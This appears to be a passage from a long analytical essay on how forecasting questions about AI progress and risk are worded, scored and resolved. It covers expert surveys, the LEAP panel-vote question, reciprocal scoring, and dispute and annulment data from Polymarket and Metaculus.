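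Questions about extinction were less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts used three versions. The first asked for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the second counted only cases where people were unable to control AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. The shares of respondents who gave a chance of at least 10% were 47%, 51% and 41%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, but different people answered each version, and chance could account for the four-point gap. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also mentions a much larger effect in a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. People who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", gave extinction probabilities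 almost a million times lower. AI Impacts knows of only one such result and doubts that it would hold up widely, but if it did, the answers would depend more on the format of the question than on what researchers know about AI.

How a question is asked can also change how risks rank. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. When all 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth. When only the experts in each field rated severity, it ranked twentieth. Both the question and the people answering it changed, so we can't tell from the rankings alone which change mattered more. No risk was among the top three for more than 27% of the experts. Shah's wording suits such scattered opinions rather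 well because a researcher need only take *at least one* concern seriously. Agreement on any single concern could stay below half for decades even if almost everyone worried about something.

### The people who don't answer

Shah's question imagines interviews in which every researcher responds, but real surveys have much lower response rates. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. It offered payment and sent many reminders, and 15% responded. Field contacted 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents than the AI Impacts survey, but its response rate was 4%.

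If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer, a survey can show a majority that doesn't exist. In the 2023 survey, 54% of respondents said that a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which advanced AI gives you what you ask for instead of what you want, was very important or among the most important in the field. If researchers who think so were twice as likely to respond as the rest, a true share of 37% would produce that 54%, because 2 × 0.37 / (2 × 0.37 + 0.63) = 0.54. The answer to Shah's question depends on whether the share is above or below one half, so a bias of this size could easily change it.

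AI Impacts has reasons to think its own bias is smaller. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question stayed to the end. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the 5%, but weaker evidence about the 54%, because two groups can give the same median probability and still disagree about how important a problem is.

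### Markets that wait for a survey

A question writer can avoid imaginary interviews by naming a real survey, but the survey's results have to be published. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) asks whether the median answer in "the next" AI Impacts survey will be above 5%. Its description mentions surveys in 2016 and 2022 and gives 2028 as a guess for the next one. But AI Impacts had already run a survey in 2023, in which the median was exactly 5%, and it ran another in 2024. An automated trader, Terminator2, bet on no, partly because the 2023 survey seemed to be the "next" one. In March 2026, days before the market was due to close, the creator said that the 2024 survey would count and extended the deadline because AI Impacts had still not published the results, which it had described as "coming soon" in October 2025.

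The threshold is also a problem, because people favor round numbers and a median can stay at one for years. If 40% of respondents answer below 5%, 20% answer exactly 5% and 40% answer above it, more than a tenth of all respondents would have to move above 5% before the median rose. Between 2022 and 2023 the median stayed at 5% while the mean fell from 14% to 9%, a large change that a question about the mean would have captured and this one did not.

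The creator of Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* planned to average all the sound surveys from that year, weighted by size. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction. He had suggested he might run a survey himself if nobody else did, and he asked 21 people at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their mean was 18.7% and their median 10%. He noticed only afterwards that he hadn't specified whether he would use each survey's mean or its median. In January 2026 he chose the mean, the more natural reading of his rules, and said he would resolve the question on his own result unless someone showed him another survey.

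Manifold's *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI* resolves according to the latest survey "conducted at" a major AI conference by June 2025. AI Impacts emails its survey to people who have published at such conferences, so a strict resolver could decide that the survey wasn't conducted at one.

### Whether opinion is moving

Recent surveys seem to show researchers becoming more cautious. In 2023, 35% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said that somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In Field's survey, 49% wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon" or never. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

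The three figures come from different questions, so they don't show a trend. The 2023 respondents could choose the current speed, which 27% did, while Field's options were about when to build AGI. Someone happy with the current pace could have picked "eventually" because she thought AGI was far off, and 42% of Field's respondents considered AGI too distant to worry about. A large survey covered by Tech Brew (2025) found, according to its organisers, that researchers' hopes and fears are broader and more complex than the public debate suggests, which is another reason not to reduce them to a single measure of caution.

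None of the three questions matches Shah's either. A researcher might want slower progress because of its effect on jobs and have no opinion about superintelligence. Another might want research to continue at full speed until the final training run of a superintelligent system, then stop until somebody had solved the remaining problems. The second researcher would count as incautious in all three surveys but would pass Shah's third test.

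A survey that repeats its wording measures change better, because any bias from the wording should be similar each time. AI Impacts has asked since 2016 whether society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now. The share saying yes was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The first rise is much too large to be chance, but the second could be, since only 263 people answered the question in 2022. A forecasting question that asked only whether the figure would rise could therefore have resolved yes because of who happened to reply.

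## Asking experts how experts will vote: the LEAP scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament with the Olympiad question, also surveys a panel of the same people about once a month. Its results therefore depend less on who happens to reply than those of AI Impacts do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, and its first three surveys. At launch, LEAP had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

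Most LEAP questions have an ordinary resolution source. For example, the institute will use company reports to determine the share of American ride-hailing trips taken in driverless cars. But one question in the first survey, on the overall pace of AI progress, will resolve according to a future vote of the panel.

### A vote in December 2030

The question describes three states of AI at the end of 2030.

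- *Slow progress*: AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes respectable short stories, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help.
- *Moderate progress*: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and write novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
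- *Rapid progress*: No freelance programmer can outperform AI. It compresses years of research into months or less and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can fix the plumbing while they wash up.

In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel whether the slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matches AI progress to date. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, and the votes will settle the question. This is a *panel vote question*, in which forecasters predict the shares of a later vote. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

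If the institute had asked how likely rapid progress was, the forecasts might have been impossible to score, because experts in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. The same survey included a question with this problem, which asked whether AI's impact by 2040 would be closer to that of credit cards, electricity or the rise of humans. The institute announced in advance that it would never resolve this question because it was "inherently subjective", and gave prizes for well-explained answers instead.

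Questions with precise criteria can be checked sooner, but they cover less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts had been too cautious about that test, but the result couldn't show whether they were also too cautious about AI in general, which the scenario question was meant to cover.

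### How a share became a chance

When the institute published its first results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The experts had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario. Yarrow Bouchard explained the difference in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). If a forecast gives Joe Biden 55% of the national vote, his chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, but it is certainly not 55%.

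Bouchard's main example has two forecasters. One is 99% sure that 30% of panelists will choose "slow", and the other is only 51% sure of it. Both answer 30%. Suppose the second forecaster divides her remaining 49% evenly between a vote of 10% and a vote of 50%. The average share she expects is then

0.51 × 30 + 0.245 × 10 + 0.245 × 50 = 30,

so 30% is still her best answer. A reader can't tell from it how confident she is, or how likely she thinks slow progress is.

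The average matters because the institute scores these predictions by squared error, so a forecaster does best by reporting the average of the vote shares she thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. A forecaster who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress might expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer is then 0.23 × 80 + 0.77 × 20 = 34%. With the same expectations about the voters, 23% would be her best answer only if she thought the chance of rapid progress was 5%, because 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23.

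The share and the chance are guaranteed to match only if the forecaster expects a unanimous panel that is always right. Bouchard gave an example of such a panel without drawing this conclusion. In the example, forecasters predict what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Bouchard thought that a forecaster who believed an eruption was 51% likely should answer 100%. Under squared error, that forecaster should answer 51%, which has an expected penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.49 for answering 100%. The institute's original reading would therefore have been correct for an event that nobody could dispute, but its scenarios are much easier to dispute than an eruption.

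The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that people had confused: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to get the most votes, and what share of the votes it will get. The institute had asked for the share, described the question in a footnote as if it were about the chance of winning the vote, and reported the answers in the main text as the chance of rapid progress. The best answer to the share question depends on the scoring formula. If the institute scored by the absolute size of the error instead of its square, the forecaster in the example above should answer 20% instead of 34%. The question didn't state the formula. It mentioned only a metric that rewards truthful answers, and referred panelists to separate instructions.

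By 2 December, after discussions with Bouchard and titotal, the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But some panelists may still have answered a different question from the one the institute asked. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, had told Bouchard that the figures were the chances of each scenario winning the vote. He called his own mistake "decent evidence that the question is too confusing to be useful". The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what panelists were supposed to predict.

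The institute may have added to the confusion by classing the vote as "ground truth", its term for questions it can check against facts. That label is accurate if the question is how panelists will vote, but the vote is only evidence about how far AI has progressed.

### What the institute said in its defence

Ezra Karger, an economist who helps run LEAP, defended asking panelists to predict each other's votes. He gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will choose "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is worthless, but he may still predict his colleagues' votes well, and the institute can reward him for doing so. titotal replied that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think the development is 50% likely and that the panel will report it correctly, or may expect panelists to vote more or less at random.

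Karger also argued that the error did not much affect the report, which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. That seems right, and titotal accepted it. But few of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress in general, so readers were especially likely to quote this one.

titotal suggested asking panelists directly for the chance of each scenario, then for the chance that each would win the vote, and finally for the share of the panel that would agree if a given scenario came true. The direct question shows what experts believe, and the institute can score the one about winning. The final question is harder to score than titotal suggests, because someone first has to decide which scenario came true. If each forecaster decides for herself, she can choose the scenario that makes her prediction look best.

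### Reciprocal scoring

LEAP's vote is one of several methods for rewarding forecasters when nobody can check the answer. Karger helped develop one of these methods, *reciprocal scoring*.

1. The organiser divides forecasters at random into two groups.
2. Each forecaster gives a probability or an estimate.
3. The organiser calculates the median of each group.
4. Members of a group earn more the closer their median is to the other group's.

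No step in this method requires knowing what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to give. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose having top forecasters predict each other's judgements in this way. This would remove the incentive to understate the risk of extinction, because forecasters could collect their rewards before anyone knew whether the world would survive.

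In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in two studies. In one, 1,284 people recruited online completed ten forecasting tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to reciprocal scoring, a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes, or a control group with no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. People under reciprocal scoring also spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as those scored on real outcomes.

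This is good evidence that the incentive makes people put in effort, but weaker evidence for the method as designed. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that participants had to predict a separate team of superforecasters, whom they probably saw as a close substitute for the truth, rather than a group like their own. In the other study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but two teams who had read the same mistaken paper would also have agreed, and nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that a government didn't adopt.

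Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. Suppose an engineer at an AI company has seen a worrying test result and puts the chance of an accident at 40%, but expects the other group's median to be 10%. She can raise her group's expected reward by moving her forecast towards 10%. Lehmann describes a similar problem in a game where two players earn points for giving a picture the same label, so somebody who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx".

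People may also agree on false answers. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, participants played a repeated game that paid them for matching each other's reports. They soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, and they were less honest than a control group on fixed pay. The game made cheating unusually easy, and telling the truth took no research, so the result may not apply to experts who answer difficult questions once.

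### Markets that settle themselves

A *self-resolving market* replaces the other group with the last trader. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a design in which traders take turns changing the market's probability. After each turn, the market has a fixed chance of closing, so nobody knows which turn will be the last. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts 20 turns on average. The final prediction determines what most of the earlier traders earn. The last trader has seen everyone else's predictions and can add her own information, so her prediction should be the best available substitute for the outcome.

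According to Lehmann, the paper proves that honest trading is approximately the best strategy if everybody else is honest. But if traders expect later traders to keep the price at 80% out of habit, they make money by leaving it there. In a related design, an ordinary market ends at a random moment and pays out at the closing price. Lehmann describes this as a bubble, because nothing outside the market determines what a contract is worth.

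There is little practical evidence about such markets. In one case, researchers ran a normal prediction market on which psychology findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. The repeats took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices, which turned out to be right for 75% of the findings. None of the participating psychologists objected, but they had traded believing that real results would decide their earnings. The case therefore doesn't show how people behave when they know from the start that no results will come.

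Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding unverifiable answers and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend them yet, mainly because respondents don't understand most of them. The confusion over LEAP's question supports this, although a vote is simpler than most of the methods in the review.

A panel vote is also less circular than reciprocal scoring or a self-resolving market. LEAP's voters will have seen five more years of AI when they vote, whereas the other group in reciprocal scoring or the last trader in a market knows little more than the forecaster does. So the engineer with the worrying test result could expect the voters to learn by 2030 what she already knows.

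### Who votes, and what they can choose

The voters in 2030 may include people who made predictions in 2025, so the panel is both the subject and the resolution source. Someone who predicted a large vote for "rapid" could improve her score by voting for it. One vote among 339 moves the result by only 0.3 percentage points, so this matters little unless many people do it. A more likely problem is that panelists who have argued for years that progress would be slow, or rapid, will see what they expected. The institute could reduce both risks by adding voters who have never made a forecast.

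The panel will also have changed by then. About 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first. By the eighth, in spring 2026, 264 of the experts and superforecasters who had answered the first were still taking part, about two-thirds of the original panel or a little more. If the panel's composition changes significantly, the question's fallback rule is that the institute will recruit a panel of 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% policy experts. Yet in the institute's report on the first three surveys, computer scientists made up 22% of the experts and economists 20%. The rule sets no threshold for a significant change.

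If half of the computer scientists and a quarter of everybody else chose "rapid", the result would be 35% under the proportions in the rule and about 30% under those in the report. The real difference could be smaller, since Murphy and colleagues found little disagreement between the professions. They weighted the professions equally when they reported the forecasts, but the question doesn't specify whether the institute will weight the votes.

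Forecasters also have to predict how voters will interpret the scenarios. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, told Bouchard that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Bouchard considered it close to human-level AI and put its chance by 2030 well below one in a thousand. AI models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so that part of the scenario no longer looks demanding, but the household robots might still. A forecaster who expects voters to be excited about AI in December 2030 should raise her prediction for "rapid", even if she thinks the excitement will be unjustified. Paying voters for agreeing with one another would make this worse, because voters would then also have a reason to choose the answer they expect to be popular.

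Bouchard originally complained that panelists could not choose "none of these". If AI stalled in 2026, "slow" would still be the best match, and a large vote for it would look the same as if AI had developed as the slow scenario describes. Progress could also be uneven. If AI in 2030 outperforms every programmer but robots still struggle with dishwashers, two voters who agree on all the facts could choose "rapid" and "slow" because one cares more about software and the other about robots.

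Murphy replied that "best matching" was meant to include outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and that the question wasn't designed to measure extremes. He said more scenarios would have made a long survey longer and might have lowered the quality of the answers. He also argued that people should judge LEAP as a collection of questions with different strengths. These are fair reasons to have only a few scenarios, but not to leave out a "none of these" option, which would have added one line.

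### How the 2026 surveys worded it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth LEAP survey. Panelists gave the *probability* that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this to happen if it did. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The probability question avoids the confusion of 2025 because it has a yes-or-no outcome and panelists state their confidence directly.

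The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a vote and a median year of 2050 if it happened. The institute's heading presents 2050 as the median forecast for AGI, leaving out the vote and the condition. A forecaster who gave those two answers would put the chance of the vote by 2050 at only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. A footnote also defines AGI differently, as a system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Almost none of today's panelists would be voting in 2065, so this question depends on replacement members even more than the one about 2030 does.

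The same survey repeated the unscored question about AI's impact by 2040. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 7 is a technology like credit cards and 8 is one like electricity. The institute can see that opinions moved even though it can't say who was right. This supports titotal's argument for including direct questions that nobody can score.

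Later surveys used the slow and rapid scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 1.65 million after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress.

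Health agencies can count the deaths, but someone still has to decide which of the two forecasts to score. The December 2030 vote could settle this if the institute set a threshold and told panelists the rules in advance. For example, a scenario could count as having occurred if at least 60% of panelists chose it. If no scenario reached 60%, the institute would annul all the conditional forecasts.

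## What half a million market contracts show about disputes

Polymarket has settled enough markets for researchers to study how often questions go wrong and which features make that more likely, which the earlier cases can't show. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) covers 802,863 markets that Polymarket listed between January 2023 and May 2026 and has since resolved. For 529,408 of them, there is a log of whether anyone formally challenged the proposed answer. Someone did in 1,634 of those markets (0.31%).

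The few disputed markets accounted for 8.6% of the money traded in the group, so the average disputed market was about 30 times as large as the average undisputed one. A challenger usually has to risk $750, and someone with $50 in a market has little reason to do that, even if the answer is plainly wrong. The 0.31% dispute rate therefore leaves out bad questions where nobody had enough money at stake to challenge the answer.

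It also includes many challenges that had little to do with wording. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classified 3,323 votes on challenged answers and found that 53.9% ended in a ruling of "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. If the same share applies to Mahrous and Di Pietro's markets, people disputed the answer itself in only about 0.14% of them. Early proposals might also explain why traders challenged 0.40% of the markets on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall within 15 minutes, because those markets leave hardly anything to interpret.

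### What disputed contracts have in common

Dispute rates varied widely with the type of resolution source.

| What settles the market | Markets | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Official sports source | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial market data | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
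| Entertainment references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

The first figure is based on about three disputes and the last on 18, so neither is precise, but the general pattern is clearer. Traders seldom challenge a source that publishes a number, though some may try to influence the number itself. They challenge more often when somebody has to interpret media coverage. The dispute rate was 1.64% for markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word.

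These raw rates mix the effect of the source with those of the subject and the date. To isolate the effects of other contract features, Mahrous and Di Pietro borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to study rare diseases. They matched each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. This gave them 1,634 disputed markets and 6,520 undisputed ones.

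Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in a contract's rules went with 23% higher odds of a dispute (95% confidence interval 14% to 34%). A difference of five grades would mean 1.23⁵ = 2.8 times the odds. The grade comes from the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which uses only sentence length and syllables per word, so an author could lower it by splitting a long sentence in two without making the rule any clearer.

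The matched comparison can't show the effect of the source, because the markets in each set share the same type of source. In a separate analysis that adjusted for topic and quarter, markets with no identifiable source had about five times the odds of a dispute as those with an automatic feed. Markets with paywalled or otherwise restricted sources had lower odds than markets with free, public ones. Perhaps this is because fewer traders can open a restricted source and find something to object to. If so, the lower odds are no reason to choose one.

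Contracts with at least one edge-case clause, which covers events such as a postponement, a tie or an unavailable source, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among those contracts, however, the ones that covered more cases had much lower odds, with a ratio of 0.25. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that contract writers add a clause when they expect trouble, so the clause marks a risky subject, and that fuller coverage then accompanies fewer disputes. This is plausible, but the data also fit another explanation, which is that a single clause could cause trouble by giving traders something new to argue about.

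All these findings are associations. A contract's author chooses its subject, source and wording together, so rewriting the contract might not change its risk. Mahrous and Di Pietro ran into this problem when they studied trading volume. Vague wording at first seemed to increase volume enormously, but the vague phrases were standard text that appeared almost only on the biggest market of each event. When they compared markets with the same structure, most of the effect disappeared, and chance could explain the rest.

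They also couldn't predict which individual markets would end in a dispute. Given one disputed and one undisputed market, their model ranked the disputed one as riskier 78% of the time. But disputes are so rare that only about 1.7% of the markets it ranked in the riskiest 5% would lead to one. If Polymarket's staff reviewed only those markets, they would miss nearly three-quarters of all disputes. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) had no more success when they gave four language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had ended in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

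### How token holders settle a challenge

A disputed Polymarket question goes through four steps.

1. A proposer submits an answer with a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who thinks the answer is wrong or premature can post an equal bond against it. The time limit ranges from two hours to two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).
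3. The first challenge resets the question, and somebody proposes an answer again. This is a cheap way to deal with premature answers.
4. If somebody challenges the new proposal as well, people who hold UMA's token vote. They vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards, which takes two to four days in all. An answer needs 65% to pass, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

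The voting system has no independent way to check what happened, so it rewards people for voting with the majority. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how decentralised prediction markets work, explains that this usually produces true answers because the truth is the obvious answer for strangers to agree on. But as in reciprocal scoring, voters who expect the majority to choose a false answer can expect to lose money by voting honestly.

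A few large holders can create that expectation. When *SoK* appeared, five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass any answer. Liu and colleagues found 24 challenged markets, out of about 3,000, in which the possible gain from a false ruling exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. UMA relies on the argument that a corrupt ruling would lower the value of its token and so hurt the attackers too. That deterrent is weak if the attackers can make more in the market than they lose on the token.

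A case from March 2025 suggests that the danger is real. Voters accepted "yes" in a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Nobody could appeal the ruling. Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who posts a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could take tokens from those who voted for a false answer and use them to compensate traders.

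Language models might make useful reviewers. Wen and colleagues asked models with web access to rule on 259 disputed markets, and the best model agreed with the final resolution in 90%. They told the models to use only information from before the ruling, but the rulings were already online, so the models may have reached some of that agreement by reading later reports. A model that agrees with the voters would also repeat their mistakes.

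Polymarket tries to prevent some disputes by clarifying the rules during trading. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counts 1,549 clarifications by market creators, most issued before anyone had proposed an answer. A clarification gives voters firmer grounds for deciding, but a trader who bought the contract before it was issued then holds a bet on slightly different terms.

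### A sale before the deadline and a filing after it

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is best known for buying and holding bitcoin. Polymarket ran a market on whether Strategy would sell any by 31 May 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only after the deadline, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Nobody disputed that Strategy had sold bitcoin. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that traders argued a sale before the deadline was enough, while Polymarket held that confirmation from outside the time frame did not count. Traders challenged two proposals to resolve the market to "no". By 2 June it was in its final review, and it resolved to "no".

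On 3 July two traders who had held "yes", William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in a New York state court. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that they allege breach of contract and deceptive practices. Their complaint describes Strategy's filing as the market's designated resolution source, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*. If so, the designated source was a document that would normally appear after the sale, yet it was disregarded because it appeared too late.

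Polymarket's reading has the practical advantage that a market can safely resolve to no. If late confirmation counted without limit, a company might reveal an old sale a year later and make that resolution wrong. But an ordinary reader of the question would not expect a sale on 30 May to count only if the company announced it within a day. The reading also gave Strategy control of the answer, because it could have turned a no into a yes by filing a few days earlier, without selling any more bitcoin. There is no sign that the company had the market in mind.

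The appeal that Liu and colleagues propose would not have solved this problem, because it assumes that every market has one correct answer. They cite the Strategy market as an example of ambiguity that question writers have to remove beforehand. The market's writers could have removed it by setting two deadlines, one for the event and one for the evidence. For the same reason, *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of timing in Polymarket prices, has to separate the date an event happened, the date a report first met the market's rules, and the date the platform resolved the market.

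The gap between an AI incident and the evidence for it could be much longer than a few days. Suppose serious incidents are equally likely in every month of 2028, and developers disclose each one six months later. A question that requires both the incident and its disclosure by 31 December 2028 would miss half of them. An author could instead ask about incidents that occur before 1 January 2029 and are confirmed by the developer or a regulator before 1 January 2030. The question would take a year longer to resolve, but a developer could no longer avoid a yes by waiting a few weeks to publish.

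### The top AI model of the month

The AI market that *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* excluded had the opposite fault, a precise deadline but no source. Kalshi listed it as "What will be the top AI model this month?" The complete rule was that the contract would resolve to yes if Anthropic's claude-opus-4-6-thinking was the top-ranked AI model at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time on 30 April 2026. Because the rule did not specify a leaderboard, Kalshi had to choose among several, such as LMArena, where users vote on models' answers, and the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

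The researchers came across the market while an AI model was trading $200 of real money for them on Kalshi. They also avoided all markets on whether someone would mention a particular word, because language models forecast those badly. Mahrous and Di Pietro found an unusually high dispute rate for the same kind of market on Polymarket.

Kalshi's rule was one short sentence, so counting syllables and measuring sentence length would have missed the problem. A trader could have found it by asking where she would look for the answer at 10:00 a.m. on the day. Later monthly versions of the market name LMArena as the source. This settles which ranking counts, but not whether the ranking measures what "top" suggests. A developer could tune a model to please LMArena's voters, and the resulting rise in rank would count as progress.

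### How often platforms cancel questions

Annulments are another measure of how often questions fail. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, and wanted to know whether AI could write questions that needed to be annulled less often.

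Their system started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, with some forecasts of company revenues. AI agents searched the web and turned these into 14,073 questions with detailed criteria. Other agents checked each question and kept it only if they rated both its quality and its clarity "great" and were very certain that an AI system could resolve it. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine. All were due to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025.

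An experienced forecaster then resolved a random 100 of them by hand and found that three needed annulment. With a standard adjustment for small samples, the estimated annulment rate is (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. Bosse and colleagues consider this at least as good as the rate for human-written questions on Metaculus.

The two percentages make the comparison look stronger than it is. The interval includes 8%, and FutureSearch's questions had at most about three months to go wrong, while some on Metaculus run for decades. FutureSearch's agents could also discard any subject that was hard to define, but a Metaculus author may care about one such subject in particular. A fairer test would compare questions that run for the same length of time on the same subjects, and have one person decide which to annul.

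All three annulled questions lacked the data needed to resolve them. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one figure, and the permitted sources for the other two questions did not publish the required data. An author can rule out the second problem by finding last month's figure in a source before naming that source in the question.

FutureSearch's automatic resolver annulled only five of the 1,499 questions. If the true rate was 3.9%, it should have annulled about 58. The three agents that usually decided, all based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, would have annulled none, because they tended to accept whatever a search result showed without checking whether the rules allowed that source. All five annulments came from a fourth agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that the system used when the other three disagreed. In the sample of 100, the system's only errors were two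 wrong answers and two missed annulments.

A low annulment rate can therefore mean that the questions were good or that the resolver always produced an answer. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's full sample, 0.4% of the markets ended in something other than a plain yes or no, a twentieth of the Metaculus rate. That doesn't make Polymarket's questions twenty times clearer, since the markets counted as resolving decisively include the one on Strategy's bitcoin.

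### From fifteen minutes to five years

Few of the contracts in these studies resemble a question about AI risk. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample, 45% of the markets were about cryptocurrency or finance, 28% about sports and only 2.5% about politics and media. Almost three-quarters dated from 2026, when Polymarket began listing huge numbers of very short markets. The sample contains only markets that had already resolved, so a market due to resolve in 2030 could not appear. None of the 12 subject groups in FutureSearch's questions was about AI.

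The longer a question stays open, the more time its source has to fail. In FutureSearch's sample, an outside event cut off the data for one question in 100 within about a quarter of a year. If every quarter carried the same 1% risk, the chance of losing the source within five years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%. A single shutdown is far too little evidence for a real estimate. Sources on AI may also be less durable than government statistics. OpenAI, for example, replaced its risk scale within months.

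The statistical patterns may not carry over to new kinds of question. Mahrous and Di Pietro's model of trading volume worked very well when trained and tested on markets from the same period, but was little better than chance when trained on older markets and tested on later ones, mainly because most of the later questions had unfamiliar forms. The patterns in disputes were more stable and appeared in both earlier and later periods. Even so, a model trained on football scores and bitcoin prices would have seen no examples similar to a question about whether an AI system has deceived its developer.

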